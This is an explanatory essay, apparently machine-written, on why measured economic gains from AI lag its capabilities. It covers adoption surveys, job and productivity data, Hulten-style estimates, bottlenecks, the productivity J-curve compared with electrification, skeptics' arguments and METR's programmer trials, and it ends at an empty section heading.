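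Trends in this series are easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed the rate among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12%. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for firms of that size on the broader question had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, so the decline was at most brief.

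Businesses have been good at predicting their own short-term AI adoption. In December 2025, 18% used AI and 21% expected to be using it within six months. The rate in mid-June 2026 was 20.6%, so their forecast missed by much less than any of the forecasts of AI companies' revenue.

Several other measures give much higher numbers:

| Measure | Estimate | Period | Who is covered | What counts as adoption |
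|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | Dec. 2025 | American businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% | Nov. 2025 to Jan. 2026 | The same, with larger employers counting for more | The same |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey, weighted by employment | 78% | Nov. 2025 | American firms | Current use of any AI technology on a list |
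| Atlanta Fed executive survey, generative AI only | 54% | Nov. 2025 | The same | Current use of generative AI |
| Survey of individuals | 41% | Nov. 2025 | American labor force | A person's own use of generative AI |
| Ramp AI Index | 55.9% | Sept. 2026 | American businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product that month |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

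Part of the tenfold range comes from comparing different years. In the last months of 2025, the Atlanta Fed survey, which supplied the American data for Yotzov and colleagues, gave a figure about four times the Census Bureau's. Most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less, so the share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of workers employed at those firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting by employment alone raises the bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. Yotzov and colleagues describe their 78% as a share of American firms, but a Federal Reserve comparison (2026) labels it as employment-weighted, so it is fairer to compare it with 32% than with 18%.

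The definition of AI also explains part of the gap. Executives in the Atlanta Fed survey chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data. Only 54% of employment was at firms that used generative AI. Across all four countries, just 41% of firms generated text with language models, the technology most people now mean by AI. A list may also remind executives of uses they would not think of when asked a single general question.

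McKinsey's survey and Ramp's index cover different populations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, counts payments for AI products by businesses in its own data, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad, although it warns that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

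These estimates are mostly accurate, but they measure different things. About a quarter of American businesses say they have used AI in the past two weeks, and a much larger share of Americans work for a business that uses it somewhere. Neither figure measures how much work AI does.

### Failed pilots and missing profits

In 2025 *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, became the standard citation for the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. In the first half of that year, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a tool built for a specific task as a success if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit.

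By that definition, 5% of organizations had succeeded. But only 20% had piloted such a tool, so most of the 95% had never tried one. Among those that had, about one in four succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organizations having tested them and 40% having put them to use successfully. All these percentages are rough because the sample was small, and the success rate depends on what executives remembered and chose to measure. The researchers partly blamed the tools' limited abilities, since they often could not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, but these were commercial products from early 2025.

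Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, claimed more broadly in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*). According to *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the data behind his claim show flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms.

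Flat totals are reasonable evidence against a large effect so far, but they can't establish that the effect is zero. AI could have raised companies' margins slightly while wages or tariffs pushed them down. A gain that every competitor shares may also reach customers as lower prices rather than appear as profit. The group that Slok calls "outside of tech" still contains many technology companies, since it omits only seven.

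Some executives report a payoff. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some increase in operating profit to AI, according to Benaich. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls with investors. Companies under pressure to justify their spending have an obvious reason to claim benefits from AI, so these statements deserve about as much caution as Slok's figure of zero.

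Brian Elliott, a consultant Peck interviewed, says that individuals report gains from AI while their companies see hardly any results. If he is right, profits are missing because of what happens between a worker's use of AI and the company's accounts, and profit figures are a poor guide to how much AI helped the worker.

### Jobs

The most careful study that found no effect on jobs is also one of the oldest. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, such as accounting and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Yotzov and colleagues summarize the result as near-zero effects on earnings and employment as of 2024. These records are much better evidence than executives' impressions, and the study covered workplaces as well as individual workers. But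 it describes the first two years of chatbots, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks.

Americans aged 22 to 25 may have fared worse. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced this group's employment by 16% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. Exposure means the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or is observed doing. The estimate controls for changes that affected a whole firm, such as equal cuts to all kinds of staff. It could still reflect other pressures that fell hardest on junior staff in these occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring after interest rates rose.

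The Danish and American results are compatible. A fall confined to the youngest workers in a few occupations would be hard to see in an average across workers of all ages. Employers can also adjust by hiring fewer people while keeping their current staff. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment told Yotzov and colleagues that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less.

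The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. These percentages presumably refer to businesses that use AI, because 5.4% reported an effect in the earlier survey, when only about 5% of all businesses used AI. Adoption grew a good deal between the two surveys, but the share reporting an effect on employment did not rise.

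The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to eliminate about 500,000 American jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce. The losses would come at large firms, while executives at small firms expected AI to lead them to hire slightly more. As the researchers note, a change that small would be hard to detect in national statistics, so the lack of a visible effect does not contradict the forecast.

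More recent data weakly suggest some job losses. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes an October analysis in which Goldman Sachs found weaker employment growth and higher unemployment in service and other non-manufacturing industries that relied more on AI. But the bank estimated that the most exposed industries fell only about 10,000 jobs short of the long-run trend over three months, and new construction jobs linked to AI roughly offset that shortfall.

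Layoff announcements suggest a far larger effect. American employers cited AI for 120,136 planned job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total and more than for any other reason. But an employer may prefer to credit AI for a cut it would have made anyway. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, said the effect was not visible in employment data. Announcements can therefore exaggerate AI's effect on jobs, while executives' reports of "no impact" can understate it.

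### National productivity

National statistics don't depend on executives' perceptions, but they combine AI's effect with everything else in an economy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, completing most of the analysis in June 2026. They conclude that AI's effects on overall productivity growth appear small so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the acceleration began before generative AI spread. They also find small and mixed effects on the labor market, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers.

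Carollo and colleagues describe the models as improving rapidly and think large, lasting effects on productivity are likely, although this review is sometimes cited as a skeptical result. Investment in AI can also have a visible effect on the economy before its use does. The review finds that companies have spent so much on data centers that the prices of memory chips and other inputs have surged, enough to add to inflation.

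The national average also conceals large differences. Labor productivity in the whole American economy grew by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, it grew by 13.7%. Eric Basmajian of the research firm EPB Research grouped that sector with finance and professional services, the industries usually considered the heaviest users of AI. Human Resources Director reports the results:

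| American private industries | Growth in output per worker, 2005 to 2022 | Growth since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, finance and professional services | 2.2% a year | About 5% a year |
| All others | 0.9% a year | 1.4% a year |

The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their acceleration of 2.8 percentage points adds roughly 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the private economy. If AI had caused all of that increase, its effect on the economy would already be considerable.

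There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the rise in American productivity. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that productivity has barely risen in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where companies can buy the same models. The American rise began in 2022, as interest rates rose and long before companies had today's AI agents. Technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could raise output per worker just by laying off the extra staff.

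Falling employment cannot explain the whole rise in output per job, however. Between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, the information sector's output grew by 35% while its employment fell by 10%, so output per job rose by 50%. If employment had stayed constant and output had grown as much, output per job would still have risen by 35%. But Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, so part of the sector's growth may come from selling AI. Those sales indicate demand for the technology, but not how much it improves other companies' work.

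The sector figures strongly suggest that something has changed in the industries that use AI most, but AI's contribution could be anywhere from modest to large. The next few years of data from industries that buy AI but do not make it should narrow that range.

### Which models the figures describe

The study periods matter because AI models changed so much between them. The Danish study ended before OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on a written test, and Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey before any model could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability.

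| Result | Period it describes | Leading models at the time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero effect on Danish earnings and employment | Through 2024 | GPT-4 and its first successors | Economic impact |
| 5% of organizations succeed with task-specific tools | First half of 2025 | Up to o3 | The step from a pilot to lasting adoption |
| 89% of executives see no productivity effect | Three years to January 2026 | From the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 | Economic impact as managers perceive it |
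| US productivity growth of 2.2% | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | From o3 to a preview of Mythos | Economic impact, mixed with everything else |
| 25% of American businesses use AI | Late October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Adoption |

Even the most recent result is weak evidence about the newest model. The census survey counts a business as an AI user whether its staff run a team of agents on GPT-6 Astra or ask a free chatbot to tidy up an email. The figure would have been almost the same if a developer had released a model twice as capable the day before the survey.

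Firms come closest to judging AI's ability when they explain why they have not bought it. Those that did not invest in 2025 told Baslandze and colleagues that the technology was immature or its capabilities uncertain, but they also mentioned untrained staff and privacy. Their doubts may be justified, but these firms have little experience with the product. Controlled experiments provide better evidence. Yotzov and colleagues cite one in which access to ChatGPT made people more productive at writing assignments, and others that found gains in programming and consulting. But those experiments measured how much AI helped people rather than what it could do alone, and they mostly used models that are now several generations old.

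None of the surveys, payroll studies or national accounts tests capability. Testing it requires a serious attempt to get the best current model to do the task. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week has probably never made such an attempt, and sales per employee would not show the result.

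## Why can a capable technology barely show in productivity figures?

A technology can become very good at particular tasks while output per hour barely rises. Sometimes the actual gain is small, because those tasks account for little of the economy's costs or because slower work around them limits the overall pace. At other times the gain is larger than the figures show, because firms are still paying to reorganize or because the statistics miss part of the benefit.

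### A small share of costs

Most estimates start from a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. By Hulten's theorem, a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) by roughly the tasks' share of total costs times the saving on them:

aggregate gain ≈ share of costs × proportion saved

If an economy spends $100 on production, $5 of it on tasks that AI can help with, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%, the economy saves $1.50. It can spend that on producing more of everything, so output rises by about 1.5%. If only a fifth of firms adopt the technology, the gain is 0.3%. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.03 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2.2% to 2.23%, for example. Economists could not find an increase that small in the national accounts, even though a manager would be delighted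 to save 30% on those tasks.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) used existing studies to apply this formula to the United States and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

| Input | Value | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labor tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ability, as researchers judged it in 2023 |
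| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% | Profitable adoption |
| Saving on labor in each such task | 27% | Ability in use, in early experiments |
| Saving on the task's total cost, given that labor is a little over half of it | 14.4% | The same, adjusted for other costs |

Multiplying the top two rows gives 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that by the saving on total cost gives the result:

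0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowered it to 0.53%.

The adoption input is the main reason the estimated gain is small. If firms used AI for every exposed task and nothing else changed, the gain would be 2.9%, more than four times the estimate. If AI saved twice as much labor on each task but firms adopted it no more widely, the gain would be only 1.3%. In practice the inputs move together, since a better model makes more tasks worth giving to AI.

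The 23% is also the weakest of the inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it saves anything. A language model costs a small monthly fee, so the profitable share could be much higher. The 27% averages two experiments with early chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support, and models have improved enormously since. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore reasonable for an economy that cautiously adopted the AI of 2023, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

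Estimates of AI's effect on productivity can differ about tenfold depending on the assumptions. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different assumptions. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to productivity growth every year, about as much as Acemoglu expected in total over a decade.

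In a 2023 report, the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani gave a still higher estimate, that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth for ten years. That compounds to about 15%, more than 20 times Acemoglu's figure. The two are not quite comparable, because labor productivity usually grows faster than total factor productivity and because Goldman's ten years begin only once adoption is widespread. But most of the gap comes from the forecasters' different expectations of how much work AI would take over.

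Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI could ultimately automate around 25% of labor tasks in rich countries. If AI saved 27% of the labor in all of those tasks, output per hour would rise by about 7%. If AI did all of them without any human labor, and the people it replaced found equally productive work, output per hour would rise by 33%. The bank's estimate of a 15% rise lies between the two, so it assumes both wide adoption and a good deal of full automation. Hatzius and colleagues warned that the boost could be "much smaller or larger", depending on the difficulty of the tasks AI learns to do and how many jobs it automates.

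Even optimists such as Goldman Sachs did not expect AI to have a measurable effect on American GDP until 2027. The bank forecast that the effect would reach 0.4 percentage points of growth a year by 2034. Both Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu forecast small effects for 2026, so small effects that year can't show which of them is right.

Hulten's formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, and Acemoglu applies it only to savings on tasks that people already do, which leaves out new products and faster science. Carollo and colleagues say AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, which could raise productivity growth for many years through inventions that no list of today's tasks includes.

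*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that accounts for innovation and for displaced workers' search for new jobs. It was written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and their results differ largely because they assume AI will do different amounts of work.

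### Bottlenecks

Most work is a sequence of steps, but the simplest version of the formula treats tasks as if a firm could speed up one without changing the others. Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. That step now takes six minutes, and the whole job takes nine hours and six minutes instead of ten hours, or 9% less time. Even a model that did the step instantly would save only six more minutes, so further progress on that step adds little until the other nine improve.

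The last steps that AI speeds up add far more to productivity than the first. In a job of ten one-hour steps, making the first step ten times faster raises output per hour by about 10%. Once nine steps are that fast, the job takes one hour and 54 minutes. Speeding up the tenth as well cuts it to one hour, which raises output per hour by 90%. Steady progress in AI could therefore produce years of slight gains followed by a large one.

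Two recent papers give other reasons to expect that pattern. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the observation that doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. For example, an analyst who cleans the data learns things that help interpret it. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Output rises once automation covers most of the group and workers no longer need the practice.

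*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) examines where in a workflow the automatable steps fall. Five consecutive steps that AI can do are worth more than five scattered ones, because AI can run through the chain without handing the work back to a person. It can make sense to give AI a step that people do better if leaving it to a person would break the chain. The data fit this account, since AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighboring ones. Two jobs with the same number of exposed tasks can therefore gain very different amounts, and average exposure across the economy hides this difference.

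Quality can be a bottleneck as well as time. In 1986 the failure of one rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 for a theory of production in which every task has to go well for the product to be worth much. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to AI. In their model the qualities of the tasks multiply instead of adding up:

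output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task *n*

A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and does each task better the more time it gets. A firm can give a task to a machine that does it at a fixed quality, and the worker then spends the freed hours on the other tasks.

A hypothetical consultant has eight hours to analyze a problem and explain the answer to a client. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Four hours on each task gives an output of 4 × 4 = 16. If AI does the analysis just as well, at quality 4, the consultant can spend all eight hours on the client, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It raises output even when the AI is somewhat worse at analysis than the consultant. But if the AI's quality is 2, output is 2 × 8 =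 16, the same as without AI, and if its quality is 1, output falls to 8.

No firm in this example would use a machine of quality 1.9, even a free one. AI could therefore improve from 1 to 1.9, a huge gain on any benchmark, without any firm adopting it or productivity changing. A little more progress would then make it worth using. In the full model, firms may also have to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable. The example is favorable to AI in one respect, because the model puts no limit on quality. That may be realistic for explanations, which a client may always want improved, but not for a tax return, which can't be improved once it is filed correctly.

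The same reasoning makes exposure a poor guide to job losses. Imas uses the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* to argue that a management consultant, whose job combines seven or eight complementary tasks, may earn more when AI takes over one or two of them. A long-haul truck driver scores lower on exposure but may be at greater risk, because driving is most of the job and a company that automates it saves the whole wage. One reader of the essay commented that a firm has little reason to pay for automating the final task until other tools handle the rest, so the consultant's job could become steadily more valuable and then disappear abruptly.

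### Reorganization comes before the gains

Removing bottlenecks usually means redesigning the work, which takes time and money. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took nearly a century to replace the operators who connected calls by hand, in part because manual switching had shaped much of the rest of its business.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain how such a redesign distorts productivity figures. National accounts record an investment when a company buys a machine, but when its staff spend months working out new procedures, retraining and reorganizing their data, the accounts mostly record wages and no product. The figures therefore understate productivity while firms are reorganizing. They overstate it later, when the new procedures raise output, because the accounts did not count most of the work behind them as investment.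 Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees normally produce goods worth $10 million a year. One year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI while the other 90 produce goods worth $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, but if the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm's true output is unchanged. The next year, all 100 return to production and make goods worth $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although true output, which includes the redesign, has grown by 15%.

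The measurement error seems to have been large for computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they counted the unrecorded investments that went with hardware and software. These investments can't be observed directly, so they inferred them partly from the value investors place on firms with more computer capital. If investors overvalued those firms, the estimate would be too high.

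Economists often cite the electric motor as a precedent. Around 1900, some two decades after the first power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to the economic historian Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Steam still supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78%.

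Factories were slow to electrify partly because they lacked cheap, reliable electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the price of power from large regional utilities fell substantially. But they attribute the delay largely to existing factories, which were designed for steam and still serviceable. In these buildings, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Replacing such a plant before it wore out was unprofitable.

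Many owners therefore added electric motors to the old arrangement. Under this "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting that ran several machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so engineers could place them in the order materials moved. Factories could spread over one story with lighter walls, because the building didn't have to hold up heavy shafting. A repair in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

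The gains were large once they arrived. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labor that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright credit higher wages as well as electricity. War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as the new factories made it possible.

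Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) recounts that American labor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1973 and 1995, half the rate of the postwar boom, and that early gains were confined to the plants that used computers most. Growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, after companies had networks, easier software and management practices that made use of them.

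These cases show that productivity gains can take a long time to appear, but they are a biased sample. Historians write about electric motors and computers because both eventually raised productivity. A technology that never did would have looked the same in its early years, so critics suspect that any disappointing figure can be excused as a delay.

For AI, the best hint of a J-curve comes from the survey of American financial executives, who perceived a larger productivity gain in 2025 (1.8%) than their revenue and employment figures implied (0.6%). They expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, matching the gain they had perceived a year earlier, and the two figures also matched within each of four broad sectors. Baslandze and colleagues propose that revenue could lag improvements in work by about a year because staff are still spending much of their time experimenting and learning.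 But the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives, and the figures would also match if they were consistently optimistic.

Spending data give some idea of how much output a J-curve could hide. The median small firm in the survey expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. The American economy produces roughly $180,000 per worker. If firms spent the same amount on unrecorded reorganization, about 0.2% of output would go unmeasured. If they spent ten times as much, the figure would be about 2%, which is close to a normal year's productivity growth. Unrecorded investment of that size is possible, but most firms that have bought a few subscriptions are probably not making it.

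### What the statistics miss

GDP counts things at the price people pay for them, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. The chatbot can even lower GDP. Someone who used to pay an accountant $200 to prepare a tax return and now does it with the chatbot has lost nothing, but measured output is $200 lower until somebody spends the money on something else.

How much productivity figures miss by leaving out free use depends on what that use is worth. If 100 million Americans each got $10 a month of benefit that they did not pay for, the total would be $12 billion a year, or 0.04% of an economy of about $30 trillion. At $100 a month each, it would be 0.4%. That larger benefit would be a real improvement in people's lives, but counting either amount would not raise a disappointing technology's economic impact to that of an industrial revolution.

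Some gains at work also do not appear in productivity figures. If an employee uses AI to finish eight hours of work in six and relaxes for the other two without telling anyone, the employee benefits, but output per paid hour does not change. Better quality is hard to record too. If a law firm uses AI to draft sounder contracts for the same fee, its revenue stays the same.

Productivity data are also noisy, particularly from quarter to quarter. Output and hours come from different surveys, agencies revise both, and a strike or a surge in imports can move the result. Suppose that quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, typically strays by two percentage points from its trend, which is if anything too calm for American data. Suppose too that analysts know exactly what the trend would have been without AI, and that one quarter's error tells them nothing about the next. They could then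 call an effect visible once it exceeded twice the uncertainty in the average:

quarters needed ≈ (2 × 2 ÷ effect)²

| Effect of AI on annual productivity growth | Time before it stands out |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs, after wide adoption) | About 2 years |
| 0.68 points (Aghion and Bunel) | About 9 years |
| 0.3 points | About 44 years |
| 0.066 points (Acemoglu) | About 900 years |

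Errors in the real data partly cancel, because a quarter that comes out too low tends to make the next one look too high, and this shortens the time needed to detect an effect. But the underlying trend is uncertain, which makes detection slower. American productivity growth has changed pace several times since the 1970s for reasons economists still dispute. An effect as large as Goldman's estimate should be hard to miss within a few years of starting. One as small as Acemoglu's would never stand out in the national figures, so failing to see it there is not evidence against it.

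### Is AI different from electricity?

There are two reasons to doubt that AI will take 30 years because electric motors did. Factories had to buy motors and eventually new buildings, but offices that want a language model already have the computers. Unlike a motor, AI can also help with its own installation by writing the software that connects it to a company's systems, drafting training materials and answering employees' questions about it at any hour.

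Current evidence supports the point about equipment, at least for the firms that use AI. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of small firms' AI spending and 54% of large firms', according to Baslandze and colleagues. They attribute only about 15% of the gains that executives expected for 2026 to additional capital per worker, which had contributed about half of the gains during the computer boom of the 1990s.

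Technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centers and renting out the results, so the businesses that use AI don't have to buy the equipment themselves. David and Wright consider the cost of scrapping plants that still worked the most important obstacle to electrifying factories. A firm that can cancel its AI subscription at the end of the month faces almost no such cost, and initial adoption has therefore been fast. Electricity took about two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half, while the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by businesses rose from under 4% to 25% in three years, though partly because the bureau broadened its question.

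Companies still need to reorganize even when access to AI is cheap. Giving everyone a chatbot while leaving procedures alone resembles group drive, which put a new source of power into an old layout. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, despite the low price, and firms cite a lack of trained staff as one reason for not investing. Needing less equipment should therefore shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

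There is much less evidence that AI speeds up its own installation. Programming tools clearly make some of the technical work cheaper, and a company that once needed consultants to connect two databases may now be able to do it in an afternoon. But no survey described here measures whether firms with better models reorganize sooner. Much of the remaining work is not technical. Somebody has to decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, which approvals to drop, and what to do with a department that has half as much work. A better model can advise on those decisions but has no authority to make them.

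The executives' forecasts offer an early test of whether AI's gains will take as long to appear as those of earlier technologies. The executives expected the productivity gain implied by revenue and employment to triple in 2026, from about 0.6% to 1.8%. Factory owners in the 1890s saw nothing like that from electric motors. If the forecast proves right, the long delays of the past will be a poor guide to AI. If the gain is still near 0.6% and executives have merely moved the 1.8% forecast to 2027, the comparison with electricity will be more plausible, but so will the suspicion that they overrated AI from the start.

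## How much of the skeptics' case concerns what AI can do?

Some well-known skeptics of AI's economic effects are not pessimistic about what AI can do. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a figure he calls very much a guess. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) says this forecast does not come from pessimism about the models' capabilities. His view of those capabilities is roughly the average of the opinions he hears, often from people working in the field.

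Cowen's reasons concern how AI will be used rather than what it can do. Government, universities and other slow adopters already make up a large part of the economy, and their share tends to grow as other sectors become more efficient. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the FDA to approve them. Cowen also argues that people who work with AI will hardly notice the improvement from one model to the next, so much of the extra intelligence will go to waste. That argument works only if the models are capable. Cowen's estimate of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave the economy about 5% larger after a decade, several times the gain Acemoglu estimated, so Cowen is a skeptic mainly in comparison with people who expect explosive growth.

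Narayanan and Kapoor also think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the models. They think the limits should be there, because a system cannot then remove them by improving its own design. They intend their thesis to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, so they did not see the disappointment with GPT-5 as support for it.

Other skeptics doubt what the models can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He has long argued that neural networks will remain unreliable at reasoning unless engineers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Dwarkesh Patel also questions the models' ability when he complains that they do not learn on the job, as employees do. Researchers can test such doubts directly by giving models the work and seeing whether they can do it.

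Doubts about AI's abilities can go out of date within weeks. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that programmers had been handed a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin attributes the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in between. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on the obstacles that skeptics had named, such as learning on the job, but the models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task. The obstacles may have been real but held agents back less than the skeptics expected.

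### Programmers with and without AI

Perhaps the best-known experiment on the skeptics' side is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In it, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

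The conditions were hard for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A programmer who knows the code that well can often make a change faster than they can explain it. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured uplift, which lies between capability and economic impact, so its result does not show that AI could not program, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Uplift can be negative even when a model does much of the work correctly. Suppose a programmer needs an hour for each task without AI. With AI, half the tasks take only ten minutes of instructing and checking. On the other half, the AI fails, and the programmer loses 70 minutes before doing the task by hand, for a total of 130 minutes. The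 average is 70 minutes per task, 17% longer than without AI, although the AI completed half the tasks.

The programmers' mistaken impressions matter at least as much as the slowdown. They were wrong about whether AI had saved them time on work they had just done, so an executive's estimate for a whole company deserves little trust. This weakens surveys of executives, whether the executives report gains or none.

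METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

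The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task had taken.

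*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives some idea of how much the missing tasks matter. In this reanalysis, the speedup was 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were most likely to hold back.

A task that took a returning programmer 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it in early 2025 and 82 later that year. METR warns that its new data are only very weak evidence for the size of this improvement. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove a large improvement either, because those in the original trial also thought AI was helping them, even though it slowed them down. Still, anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in late 2026 is relying on models that are several generations old and a result that METR no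 longer considers current.

### Freelance projects and office work

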